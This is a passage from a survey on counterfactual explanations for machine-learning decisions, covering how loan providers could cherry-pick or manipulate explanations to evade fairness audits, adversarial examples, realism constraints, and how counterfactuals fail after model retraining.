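With *partial procedural access*, the auditor lacks something she needs to reproduce Bob's answers, such as the random seeds, so she has to judge whether they look typical of the method. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, each covering the same 500 people. In each pair, one search could change any feature and the other could not change the sensitive ones. The restricted search needed fewer changes on average in 25 of the 100 pairs, so an auditor can't tell from the number of changes whether Bob restricted the search.

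This happens because this version of DiCE replaces one feature with the value of a randomly chosen person in the data, then tries two features, then three, and stops as soon as the decision changes. With fewer features to try, it may reach a useful one sooner. A restricted exact search could at best tie with an unrestricted one, because every counterfactual available to the restricted search is also available to the unrestricted one.

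With *explanation-only access*, the auditor has only the letters, for example when refused applicants pool them or take them to a journalist. Hinns and colleagues prove that the auditor cannot detect cherry-picking in this case if the model, the method and the ranking rule are unrestricted. Any counterfactual could be produced by some model and some method, so every counterfactual is a candidate. To clear Bob, the auditor would have to show that none of them ranks above the one he sent, and in general no procedure can do this.

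The proposition assumes an auditor who knows almost nothing, not even the rule Bob was supposed to follow, so it is not surprising that she can't tell whether he followed it. Hinns and colleagues add that computers store numbers with limited precision, so the candidates are countable and usually finite, and checking them all is possible in principle but infeasible in practice. A single higher-ranked candidate is enough to show that Bob broke the rule. To show that he followed it, an auditor with the model and a fixed distance could sometimes use an exact solver instead of checking every candidate.

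Even a little knowledge about the model can help an auditor. Suppose Bob says his model is linear, but he writes to refused women that they need to earn more than €50,000 and to refused men that they need to earn less than that. In a linear model, extra income can't help one group and hurt the other, so he is lying about the model. The auditor still wouldn't know which explanations he held back.

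### Models trained to mislead an honest search

Auditors can be misled even when they run the search themselves. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained models so that standard searches return valid counterfactuals that hide an advantage for one group.

Slack and colleagues imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a model offers two groups equally easy *recourse*, meaning actions that would get a refused person a better decision later. She finds a counterfactual for every refused person and compares the groups' average distances between person and counterfactual. The searches that Slack and colleagues attacked can stop at different local minima depending on where they start.

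The training exploits this by first finding a small, fixed change to the inputs that brings members of the favoured group close to or across the approval boundary. It then adjusts the model so that searches from people's real figures end about equally far away for both groups, while searches from the favoured group's altered figures end much nearer. In one loan example, changing a man's age by half a year before the search led to a counterfactual that required much smaller changes.

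One of the two datasets describes American communities, and the models predict whether each has a high risk of violent crime. The favoured group consists of communities that are not majority-black. The table gives the average distance to the counterfactual, always measured from the community's real figures.

| Search method | Majority-black | Other | Other, after the small change | Times cheaper |
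|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 | 20.1 |
| Same, favouring fewer changes | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 | 2.3 |
| Guided by typical cases | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 | 2.6 |
| DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 | 4.5 |

An auditor would see almost no difference between the groups, except with DiCE, where a gap of 7 might make her suspicious. On German loan data, with men as the favoured group, the small change roughly halved how much they had to alter to get a favourable decision. The manipulation had little effect on accuracy. An ordinary network classified 81.2% of the communities correctly, and the manipulated ones between 77.9% and 81.1%. On the loans, the ordinary network classified 71.1% correctly, and the manipulated ones between 69.0% and 72.0%.

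Because the 1.76 is measured from the real figures, these communities had valid counterfactuals at about that distance even without the small change. The ordinary search returned ones about 20 times farther away. Each answer was true of the model's outputs, but the auditor wrongly treated it as the smallest sufficient change, which the search had never established.

A proof that no closer counterfactual exists would defeat this attack, and Slack and colleagues call for methods that guarantee this. That would be difficult for their networks, which had four layers of 200 units, because Karimi and colleagues' exact method could take hours on much smaller ones. Slack and colleagues therefore tried simpler defences. Adding random noise to the starting point reduced the advantage from 20 times to 1.2 times, and the manipulated model's accuracy fell to 75.3%. Starting from a completely random point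 left an advantage of 4.3 times. Searching over fewer features or using a smaller network also helped, but accuracy fell from about 80% to 72% when the network had a quarter of the parameters.

The attacker also has to know which search the auditor will use. Slack and colleagues think this is realistic because public agencies often publish their tests in advance.

### Limiting the provider's choice

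Wachter and colleagues suggested from the start that several different counterfactuals may be more helpful than the single closest one. To keep the list short, *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* describes using a *Pareto front*, which excludes an explanation if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If the criteria are the increases in income and in savings, Ana's list would include an income of 40 and, as a separate option, savings of 15, but not an income of 60. This answers much of Rudin's objection, because Ana could choose the change that is easier for her without the bank knowing her costs, and she could save instead if the raise turned out to be harder than expected.

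Diverse sets are less reliable at preventing concealment. If changing gender were Alice's only counterfactual with a single change, a complete Pareto front that counted changes would have to include it. But Bob could leave gender out of the search, arguing that Alice can't act on it. Goethals and colleagues point out that DiCE has a setting for which features it may change. Leaving gender out makes sense if Alice only wants to know how to get a loan next time, but it removes the counterfactual she needs most if she wants to contest the refusal. Brughmans and colleagues add that showing every counterfactual could overwhelm people and reveal a company's model.

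Fixing the distance and the tie-break in advance would stop Bob from changing his rule after seeing the candidates. He could still pick a rule he expects to favour him, such as a distance that counts a change of gender as very large. Someone other than the provider should therefore set the rule. Hinns and colleagues want regulators to agree on standards for each field, such as banking, and Goethals and colleagues want the people affected to have a say.

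Publishing the procedure still leaves a provider room to choose among explanations. If an auditor reruns Bob's code and gets the same letter, she knows that his stated procedure could have produced it, but not whether he tried 50 random seeds and published the letter he liked. Hinns and colleagues suggest that providers commit to their seeds beforehand and state limits on computation in search steps rather than time, because a time limit gives different results on different machines. An exact search with a fixed tie-break would leave no seeds to choose. Brughmans and colleagues suggest that a third party review everything that led to the explanation, including the choice of data and model.

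Recipients could also query the model themselves. Huang and Grote argue that no procedure generates a single counterfactual that is enough to contest a decision, so people should be able to request several and decide what to ask about. This moves power from the institution to the person and makes it harder for the institution to show only the explanations that suit it. Alice would need to run the model only once, on her own application with the gender changed. No distance, ranking or random seed would affect the answer. Huang and Grote warn that more answers increase the risk to privacy and that people may not know which questions would produce useful evidence. Alice might never think to ask about gender, but an auditor could run the same test for her.

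### Is a selective truth unfaithful?

Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, list "unfaithful" and "cherry-picked" as separate faults. Their example of an unfaithful explanation cites a loan applicant's stable employment, which the model doesn't use. In their cherry-picked example, the bank tells her that she would have been approved with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a loan $100,000 smaller, but deliberately withholds that she would have been approved if she were a man. Rerunning the model with changed inputs can expose the unfaithful explanation, because changing employment stability has no effect. The cherry-picked explanation passes this test, because the model would approve the application with the changes the bank listed.

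This distinction is right for a counterfactual's claims about outputs. Bob's letter to Alice is faithful to the model's outputs, and withholding the other counterfactual doesn't make it false. Bob, not the counterfactual, is responsible for the unfaithfulness. If he also tells her that he reported the explanation with the fewest changes, he makes a false statement about his own procedure, not about the model. If he writes that he refused her because of her income and years of work, he goes beyond the counterfactual and gives a misleading account of his reasons, since changing her gender would have been enough to change the decision.

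Alice can be misled even when nobody is dishonest. A random seed may happen to produce a counterfactual that doesn't mention gender, or the bank may leave gender out of its counterfactuals in good faith because applicants can't change it. She then believes, just as she did after Bob's letter, that her gender made no difference, and she has no reason to complain. So a bank can test every counterfactual it sends and still leave applicants with false beliefs about how its model works.

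Rudin's preferred remedy, a readable model, works better here because if the bank published its rule, every applicant could see any separate threshold for women, whichever explanation the bank chose to send. Goethals and colleagues so far see no comparable manipulation problem with readable models, and they also recommend giving such models more attention where the stakes are high.

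## Counterfactuals that do not resemble real data

Suppose the bank replaces its rule with a neural network that also uses the income tax each applicant paid last year. Among real applicants, tax rises with income, and both correlate with repayment. Ana paid 6 in tax. The smallest change that gets her the loan might be to raise her tax to 8 and leave her income at 34. The network would approve that application, so the counterfactual is valid, but nobody with an income of 34 pays 8 in tax.

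A search for the smallest change easily produces combinations like this one. The distance counts each feature separately, so raising Ana's income to match her tax would make the change larger. The *data manifold* is the region of input space where realistic cases lie, and training fits a model only to cases in that region. The model still returns an output for inputs outside it, but that output depends on how the model happens to extrapolate.

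### Adversarial examples

The problem is much worse with images, because they have so many features. Take a linear classifier with one weight for each pixel's brightness. If we change every pixel by a small amount *ε*, in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by

> *ε* × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|)

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, *ε* is 0.01 and the weights have an average size of 0.5. With three features, the score rises by 0.015. With the 784 pixels of a small picture of a digit, it rises by 3.92, although hardly anyone would notice the difference. *Explaining Classifiers Using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (Elliott, 2021) describes this adding-up across pixels as one of two compelling explanations for how such small changes can have large effects. The other is that the effect of a small change can grow exponentially with the depth of a network,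 which covers cases where changing a single pixel is enough.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, adds that image classifiers have few classes and that training images from different classes are far apart. An input that is close to a given image but is assigned to another class is therefore probably unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier is unreliable on such inputs.

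*Adversarial examples* are inputs that someone has altered, usually in ways people barely see, so that a model misclassifies them. In one well-known case, software classified a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle. Wachter and colleagues wrote that an adversarial example is "a counterfactual by a different name", but they saw two differences. Work on adversarial examples used distances that favour tiny changes to many pixels, and the resulting images were not "possible worlds", because no real image looks like them.

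### Whether the two differ in kind

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both proposed differences between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples. Other researchers had shown that changing one pixel is enough to move most images into at least one other class. That change is sparse and visible, but it explains nothing. Adversarial images can also exist in the real world. They can fool classifiers even after being printed and photographed with a poor camera, so an attacker could put one up in the street.

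Browne and Swift argue that the two methods solve the same mathematical problem but differ in what the features mean to people. Ana understands a counterfactual about her income, but nobody learns much from hearing that software labelled a picture "building" because of how red one pixel was. They think counterfactuals could explain image classifiers if researchers could find meaningful units inside the network. For example, the explanation might be that the label would have been "car" if a unit that responds to hubcaps had been more active.

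Freiesleben replies that the meaning of the features can't define the difference between counterfactuals and adversarial examples, since researchers have produced understandable counterfactuals for images and adversarial examples for tables of data. For example, a loan applicant might get approved by claiming two more pets than she has, if the bank never checks. Freiesleben argues instead that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly. A perfect classifier of handwritten digits would have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals. The closest counterfactual to a picture of a 3 might be a similar picture that really is a 9. Freiesleben also sees a less important difference, which is that a counterfactual should be as close as possible to the original input, while an adversarial example can be farther away and still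 work.

The perfect classifier shows that the two concepts differ, but the test is hard to apply to Ana. Whether the network is wrong to approve someone with an income of 34 and tax of 8 depends on whether that person would repay, and no such person exists. Freiesleben accepts that some inputs have no true label. In practice, the methods often overlap. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identify conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactuals and adversarial examples are equivalent, and derive limits on how far apart their answers can be.

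The output claim still holds, because the model does return the other decision for an adversarial example. The dispute is about what people learn from that.

### Counterfactuals with no connection to the training data

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, looked for the same problem in data with few features. In one small example, a three-tree random forest assigns a little square in the middle of one class's region to the other class, although the square contains no training cases. A counterfactual inside the square is valid, but it comes from a quirk of the model. They think a physician would find such an explanation useless, or even dangerous, because no existing medical case supports it.

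They call a counterfactual *justified* if a continuous path leads from it to a training case that the model classifies correctly, and the model gives the same decision all along the path. Since nobody can check every point on a path, they use chains of points in which each step is shorter than a small distance *ε*. Their test for a given person works like this:

1. Find the nearest training case that the model correctly puts in the other class, and draw a ball around the person that just reaches it.
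2. Sample many points in the ball, run the model on them, and keep those that get the other decision.
3. Group the points that chains connect. The group containing the training case is justified.
4. For the remaining groups, widen the search to the next nearest training case, and continue until each group either joins a training case or stops growing.

A second test applies the same idea to the counterfactuals that existing methods return. It covers only the more vulnerable cases, where over a quarter of the sampled points with the other decision were unjustified. The last three columns of the table show the percentage of counterfactuals that failed.

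| Data | Cases with unjustified points nearby | HCLS | Growing Spheres | LORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 41 | 37 | 37 | 30 |
| Half-moons (artificial) | 37 | 17 | 33 | 17 |
| Boston housing, random forest | 63 | 14 | 16 | 0 |
| Boston housing, support vector machine | 29 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Reoffending | 81 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The methods produced unjustified counterfactuals much less often than the first column might suggest, although its figures are alarming, particularly for reoffending. On the housing and reoffending data, at least 84% of the counterfactuals were justified, even though these were the cases most at risk. The highest failure rates come from the iris and half-moons data, which Laugel and colleagues treat as illustrations. They left data with many features, where the danger is probably greater, for later work.

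A counterfactual can also be connected to real data and still be unrealistic. Under the bank's original rule, the approved applications form one connected region. If the bank was right to approve even one applicant in its records, every counterfactual is justified, including one that gives Ana an income of 40 million. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019), a workshop paper by members of the same team, therefore adds a proximity requirement. Its score is the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest correctly classified training case, divided by the distance from that case to its own nearest neighbour in the class. On the iris data, one method scored below 3 for 86.7% of cases and around 14 for some of the others, whose counterfactuals were far from any measured flower.

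### Letting a second model judge what is realistic

The usual remedy is to train a second model on real data and use it to keep the search among cases that resemble that data. REVISE uses a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses each case into a few numbers and rebuilds the case from them. REVISE changes those numbers instead of the features, so it searches only cases that the autoencoder can build. If the autoencoder has learned that tax rises with income, it is unlikely to build an applicant with an income of 34 and tax of 8. For images, newer methods use diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise in many steps.

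The bank still runs its own model on the result, so the claim about that model's output is still exact. But the autoencoder affects which counterfactual the search finds. Suppose very few people in the training data have low incomes and large savings. The autoencoder might never generate such an applicant, and Ana would never learn that savings of 15 would have got her the loan.

Altmeyer and colleagues argue that this can make an explanation look better than the model warrants. They trained a simple network to recognize handwritten digits with over 90% accuracy, then used three methods to turn a picture of a 9 into a 7. Wachter and colleagues' search method produced a picture almost indistinguishable from the original 9. A method that looks for inputs on which the network is confident produced something like an adversarial example. REVISE produced a much more plausible 7. All three have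 full fidelity because the network classified each as a 7 with high probability, so fidelity gives no reason to prefer any of them as an account of the network.

### Faithfulness to what the classifier has learned

Altmeyer and colleagues distinguish two distributions to choose between such pictures. A counterfactual is *plausible* if it could have come from the real cases in the target class, such as real pictures of a 7. It is *faithful* if it could have come from the distribution the classifier has learned for that class.

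They estimate the learned distribution from the classifier's raw score for the class. The *energy* *E*(*x*) is this score with its sign reversed, so inputs with a high score have low energy and count as typical. To draw a sample, one starts from random noise and repeats the step

> *x*ⱼ₊₁ = *x*ⱼ − (*ε*ⱼ²/2) ∇*E*(*x*ⱼ) + *ε*ⱼ*r*ⱼ

The middle term moves the input a little towards lower energy, and *r*ⱼ is fresh random noise, which keeps the samples from all ending at the same point. A counterfactual's *unfaithfulness* is its average distance from many such samples, and its *implausibility* is its average distance from real cases in the target class.

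Their search method, ECCCo, minimizes

> *L*(*x*′) + *λ*₁*d*(*x*, *x*′) + *λ*₂*E*(*x*′) + *λ*₃*Ω*(*x*′)

The first two terms, as in the search of Wachter and colleagues, penalize missing the target class and making large changes. The energy term pulls the counterfactual towards inputs that the classifier scores as typical of the target class. The last term penalizes uncertainty. It uses held-out data to determine which classes remain plausible for an input, and grows when there are several. A variant, ECCCo+, searches only along the main directions in which the data vary.

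The table shows results on California housing data for two groups of networks, one with ordinary training and one also trained to generate realistic cases. Lower values are better throughout.

| Method | Ordinary: unfaithfulness | Ordinary: implausibility | Generative: unfaithfulness | Generative: implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
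| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |

REVISE's counterfactuals were equally realistic for the ordinary networks and the generative ones, so someone who saw only those would not suspect that the networks differed. ECCCo's were nearly three times as far from real cases for the ordinary networks as for the generative ones. Altmeyer and colleagues intend this difference, because ECCCo is meant to give realistic counterfactuals only when the model has learned realistic ones.

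The differences in faithfulness between methods are fairly small. For the simple digit network, ECCCo scored 0.243, Wachter and colleagues' search 0.247 and REVISE 0.248. ECCCo also has an advantage in this comparison because it minimizes the same energy that produces the samples.

### Has a classifier learned a distribution at all?

Ordinary training teaches a classifier to separate classes, which it can do without learning what typical members of each class look like. The network's probabilities depend only on the differences between its raw scores, so scores of 2 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse" give the same probabilities as scores of 7 and 5. Adding the same amount to both scores changes no decision or probability, even if that amount varies from one applicant to the next. But the energy depends on the approval score alone, so these additions could completely change the supposed distribution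 of approved applicants.

Two networks with identical outputs for every input can have different faithful counterfactuals in this sense, because the definition depends on something inside the network that nobody can recover from the network's decisions.

The second bank's linear model, which computes 2 × income + 2 × savings − debt, illustrates the difficulty. If we treat this total as the score for approval, the energy keeps falling as income rises, so the most "typical" approved applicant would have the largest income and savings that the application form accepts. The model separates approvals from refusals without representing what approved applicants are usually like. Altmeyer and colleagues report that ECCCo sometimes overshoots unless they tune it carefully, as one would expect from scores like these.

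This objection is much weaker for the generative networks, because their training shapes the energy to fit real data. For the ordinary networks, ECCCo's unrealistic counterfactuals could mean that they learned an unrealistic picture of the class, as Altmeyer and colleagues suggest, or that they learned none. The measure can't be used to distinguish between these possibilities. It also works only for models whose score changes smoothly, which rules out the decision trees that many lenders might use.

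### Changing the model

If implausible counterfactuals come from the model, one can try to train a better model. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) generate counterfactuals while the network is still learning. They compare each finished counterfactual with a real case from its target class, and adjust the network to give the real case lower energy and the counterfactual higher energy. They also train the network to keep its original answer on unfinished counterfactuals from early in each search, when no feature has changed by more than a small amount. This protects the network against adversarial examples.

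The method protects a feature that people can't change, such as age, by leaving it out of the comparison. The network then has to separate realistic from unrealistic cases using the other features, which usually makes it depend less on age.

The table compares networks trained this way with ordinarily trained networks, using ECCCo to explain both. The first two columns show the percentage reduction in implausibility, one measured by the average distance to real cases and the other by comparing the counterfactuals as a group with the real cases as a group. The last column shows the reduction in the size of the change people need when some features are protected. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

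| Data | Average distance | Group comparison | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0 | 34* | 4 |
| California housing | 11* | 63* | 44* |
| Credit card default | 10* | 50* | −18* |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11* | 25* | 66* |
| Handwritten digits | 6* | −70 | −35* |

Implausibility fell most on an artificial dataset of concentric circles, by more than 90% on the group comparison. On real data, average distance improved by around 10% at best, though the group comparison improved more. Protecting features backfired on credit card defaults and digits, making the necessary changes larger. The networks became more robust to adversarial examples on all the datasets.

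Altmeyer and colleagues partly agree with Rudin, since they too want to fix the model instead of adding a better explanation to a bad model. Their new network is still a black box, though. A bank that adopted this training could give future applicants more realistic counterfactuals, but they would describe the new network and would not explain why the old one refused Ana.

### Flips that survive in a second model

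Even a search that stays on the manifold can return adversarial examples, because a classifier's output can also vary erratically between realistic images. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, tested for this by training a second network, with a different random initialization, to imitate the classifier. If a counterfactual also changes the second network's decision, it probably doesn't depend on chance features of the classifier's weights.

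The paper compares four methods, all of which use a diffusion model to keep images realistic. Its own method, SCE, also searches on a smoothed imitation of the classifier, so that small irregularities don't divert the search, and then checks the result on the real one. The table gives the percentage of successful counterfactuals that also worked on the second network.

| Classifier's task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
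|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling or not | 98 | 91 | 78 | 93 |
| Blond or not | 80 | 64 | 52 | 98 |
| Smiling or not, with a planted clue | 56 | 12 | 15 | 100 |
| Tumour or healthy tissue | 29 | 45 | 60 | 100 |

The planted clue was a mark like a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, and it appeared more often with one answer than with the other. On that task, almost nine in ten of DiME's counterfactuals failed on the second network, although a generative model had kept them realistic. SCE did better partly because it searches on one imitation of the classifier and the test uses another. SCE also found counterfactuals for only 53% of the tissue images, compared with 93% for DiME.

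A more practical test is to use the counterfactuals to repair the classifier. A simulated expert picks out those that changed only an irrelevant feature, such as the copyright tag, and adds them to the training data with their original label. The classifier then learns to ignore the tag. On the planted-clue task, SCE's counterfactuals removed 70% of the classifier's errors, compared with 38% for ACE's and 3% for DiME's.

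In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) now trust the repair test more than the second network, because a meaningless pattern can fool both networks, just as some adversarial patterns fool many models. On the blond-hair task, 96.5% of SCE's counterfactuals worked on the second network, but SCE often achieved this by painting masks and textures onto faces, and its counterfactuals removed 23% of the errors. The team's newer method, DiDAE, scored 83% on the second network but removed 36% of the errors. The SCE figures come from a single run.

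DiDAE changes one learned feature of an image at a time and has a diffusion model draw the result. It showed that a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars relied on rail tracks and even called an empty track a freight car. Nobody had reported this shortcut before. A linear model imitating another classifier, which separates fireboats from lifeboats, predicted that changing one feature would alter the decision for 309 images. When Bender and colleagues generated the images, ran the real classifier and checked that the intended feature had changed, only 4 of these predictions held up. They acknowledge that DiDAE's findings depend on the quality of its features and image generator.

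### What a realism constraint can hide

An unrealistic counterfactual is still a true statement about the model, and sometimes it is the one an auditor most needs. Suppose the bank's new network uses tax and ignores income. A realistic counterfactual would raise income to 40 and tax to 8, and Ana would naturally think that her income mattered. Someone would have to run the network on an application with an income of 34 and tax of 8 to find out that it doesn't, but a realism constraint excludes that application.

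Likewise, only an input that no real person has could distinguish the two models in Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof. The check for superfluous features also depends on such inputs, because it undoes some of a counterfactual's changes and keeps the others. So a bank that allows only realistic inputs gives up the best defense of counterfactuals against Rudin's charge that an explanation can use different features from the model.

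Even if tax and income have always risen together, it matters which feature the network uses, because the government might cut taxes. People with an income of 40 would then pay less than 8, and the network would start refusing them. An applicant could also overstate her tax if the bank doesn't check it. Freiesleben imagines a postal service that pays senders €5 for every letter its digit-reading software sends to the wrong address, and an attacker who collects the money by adding dots around the digits. The postal service would want to know about those dots, no matter how odd they look.

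Researchers also disagree about why adversarial examples exist. Some place them in regions where data rarely occur. Others, in work that Freiesleben describes, trace them to patterns that predict the right class in real images but that people don't use. If the second view is right, an adversarial example can reveal a pattern the classifier also relies on for ordinary photographs, and a constraint that favours recognizable pictures would hide it. Bender and colleagues work hard to make their images realistic, but they agree that a low-quality image that shows which features a classifier uses is more useful than a high-quality one that doesn't.

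Such discoveries are less useful to Ana. She can't honestly pay tax of 8 on an income of 34, so a letter suggesting it would be absurd. The bank could send her the closest realistic counterfactual and give its auditors the closest one of any kind. If the auditors' counterfactual is much closer to her application than the realistic one, they know that the network's decision can change for reasons unrelated to how real applicants differ.

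## Counterfactuals after the model is retrained

Suppose Ana gets a raise and applies again a year later with an income of 40. Her savings are still 9 and her debt is still 12. The bank has since retrained its model on newer repayment records, and the income threshold has moved from 40 to 41, so the new model rejects her application.

Retraining can make Ana's old counterfactual fail, as it does here, because the new model refuses an application with an income of 40. It can also change the closest counterfactual to her original application, which is now an income of 41. The closest counterfactual must change if the old one fails, but it can also change when the old one still works. If the threshold had dropped to 39, Ana would have got her loan with an income of 40, but a new letter would have given 39.

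Ana might have received a different explanation even without retraining, because the bank could have trained another model in the first place. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) gives the example of an applicant who needs £5,000 more income under one model and £15,000 more under another that is just as accurate. An exact search with an agreed distance would keep search methods from returning different counterfactuals for a fixed model, but it would not remove this difference between models. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reports that counterfactuals from one near-optimal model often fail on others.

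### Why the smallest changes fail first

An exact search puts Ana's counterfactual right on the threshold, so it fails if the threshold rises at all. If retraining is as likely to raise the threshold as to lower it, she has an even chance of a second refusal. A search that stops a little past the threshold gives her some margin.

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, estimate how much a margin helps with a linear model. They assume that the search overshoots the boundary by varying amounts, which follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1/*ρ*. If the boundary then moves outward by *δ*, the share of counterfactuals that fail is

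> 1 − *e*^(−*ρδ*)

If counterfactuals overshoot the threshold by 0.5 on average, raising it by 1 makes 86% of them fail, compared with 39% if the average overshoot is 2. So a search for the smallest change, like that of Wachter and colleagues, favours the counterfactuals most likely to fail.

The boundary can move even if the new model is no more accurate than the old one. Suppose nobody in the bank's records had an income between 38 and 42, and people below this gap mostly defaulted while people above it mostly repaid. Thresholds of 39, 40 and 41 then fit the records equally well. The threshold the model learns may depend on how the bank prepared the data, on noise in the records or on the random numbers that start the training. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) lists all three as reasons why equally good models differ. Researchers call the collection of nearly equally accurate models the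 *Rashomon set*.

The models can also differ in the features they use. Rudin points out that when features are highly correlated, very different linear models can perform equally well. If income and tax rise together among the bank's applicants, the first model might rely mainly on income and the retrained model mainly on tax. Ana's second letter would then mention a different feature, not just a different amount.

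### The first experiments

Rawal and colleagues were the first to measure how well counterfactuals hold up when a model is updated because the data have changed. They trained a model, found counterfactuals for the people it turned down, and then tested those counterfactuals on a second model of the same type trained on different data. The bail records came from 1978 and 1980, the school records from Jordan and Kuwait, and the credit records from the original and corrected versions of a German dataset. The table shows the percentage of counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' search that failed.

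| Model | Bail | Schools | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98 | 66 | 4 |
| Linear support vector machine | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Random forest | 1 | 76 | 37 |
| Boosted trees | 0 | 57 | 24 |
| Small neural network | 91 | 50 | No counterfactuals found |
| Larger neural network | 0 | 30 | 0 |

On the bail data, logistic regression classified 94% of cases correctly before the update and 95% after it, yet 98% of its counterfactuals failed. A high failure rate therefore doesn't mean that either model was bad. The failure rates vary too much to identify a typical one, and the school data covered only about 250 students. In each result for the support vector machine, either all or none of the counterfactuals failed, perhaps because a linear model has a single flat boundary, and a small shift in that boundary can put everybody's counterfactual on the wrong side.

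Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) found in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* that counterfactuals can fail after retraining even when the data hardly change or don't change at all. For each dataset, they trained a neural network and found its counterfactuals, then trained 100 more networks that differed only in their random starting weights. In a second test, they kept the starting weights and left one randomly chosen case out of the training data each time. On the German credit data, between 56% and 61% of the counterfactuals from searches for the smallest change failed with new starting weights, and between 28% and 41% failed with one case left out. On a dataset about seizures, 94% of the counterfactuals from one search method failed in both tests.

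A larger change doesn't reliably keep a counterfactual valid after retraining. A neural network's decision boundary can twist, so someone who moves well past the nearest part of it may end up close to another part. Across the methods that Black and colleagues compared, the size of the change explained 17% of the variation in failure rates on one dataset and at most 6% on the other five. They prove that linear models are the only ones in which distance from the original input is always a good guide to distance from the boundary. Their own method starts from an ordinary counterfactual and looks nearby for a point where the network is confident and its score changes slowly. On the German credit data, this reduced the failure rate after retraining with new starting weights to between 6% and 12%, but made the average change 1.4 to 3 times as large.

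### Preparing for the worst case

A counterfactual is *robust* if it stays valid after the model changes. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, introduced ROAR, which they describe as the first method for finding robust counterfactuals. The user decides how far the model's weights might move, and ROAR then works as follows:

1. Start with the applicant's own figures as the candidate.
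2. Among all the allowed changes to the weights, find the one that makes approval of the candidate least likely.
3. Adjust the candidate slightly to improve its score under those weights, with a penalty for moving away from the applicant's real figures.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the result stops improving.

For example, the second bank's linear model approves an application if 2 × income + 2 × savings − debt is at least 92, so Ana needs an income of 43 if nothing else changes. If retraining can move each of the three weights by up to 0.1, the worst case for her is a model that multiplies income and savings by 1.9 and debt by −1.1. Under that model, an income of 43 gives her a total of only 85.6, and she needs an income of about 46.4 to reach 92. With that income, she would get the loan from every linear model within these limits that keeps the same threshold.

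The guarantee holds only for changes within the limits. If retraining lowered the weight on income to 1.7, the bank would refuse Ana at 46.4. The guarantee also doesn't cover a switch to another type of model. ROAR guarantees less than this calculation does, because it weighs the worst-case score against distance and may not find the best compromise. For a neural network, it also uses a linear approximation of the model near the applicant, which is the kind of surrogate that counterfactuals were supposed to avoid.

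### Eight kinds of model change

Researchers had tested each robust method on model changes they chose themselves, so the results were not comparable. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) tested six robust methods and two ordinary ones on the same changes. They trained five small neural networks on each of four datasets, which covered breast tumours, diabetes, wine quality and home-equity credit lines. They used each method to look for one counterfactual for each of 3,093 unfavourable decisions. They then made 25 versions of every network for each of eight kinds of change, and ran all 200 versions on the original network's counterfactuals.

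| Kind of change | What was different | Predictions changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Training cases drawn at random with repeats, so some are missing | 4.92 |
| Architecture | Width and depth of the network | 4.69 |
| New initialization | Random starting weights | 4.57 |
| Label update | 1–10% of training labels flipped | 3.69 |
| Training configuration | Training algorithm and its settings | 3.10 |
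| Data addition | Extra cases from a reserved pool | 2.18 |
| Data deletion | 1–10% of training cases removed | 1.87 |
| Parameter perturbation | Small random changes to the finished weights | 0.95 |

On the breast tumour data, 96% of the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' search survived the parameter perturbations, but only 50% survived a new initialization, as one would expect if the boundary were equally likely to move either way. Of the counterfactuals from a robust method called APΔS, 94% survived the perturbations but only 11% survived a new initialization.

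APΔS tests each candidate counterfactual on randomly perturbed copies of the network, and its guarantee covers only perturbations up to the size tested. Kostrzewa and Zięba set that size by giving each network a small update with new data. On the tumour data, the update moved no weight by more than 0.008. Networks trained from different starting weights differed by more than 0.6 in at least one weight, even though such networks can make very similar predictions. In a small trial on the tumour and diabetes data, APΔS found no counterfactuals when it was set to allow for differences that large.

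BetaRCE avoids this problem by testing candidates on retrained models. In the benchmark, it trained 32 networks on bootstrap samples. For each applicant, it found an ordinary counterfactual and searched outward from there. It accepted a point only if enough of the 32 networks approved it to give 95% confidence that at least 90% of all networks trained this way would approve it. If we treat every approval rate as equally likely beforehand, all 32 networks have to approve the point. With 95% confidence, 32 approvals put the rate above 91%, while 31 put it only above 86%. The guarantee applies to networks trained in the same way as the 32, which all had the original network's starting weights.

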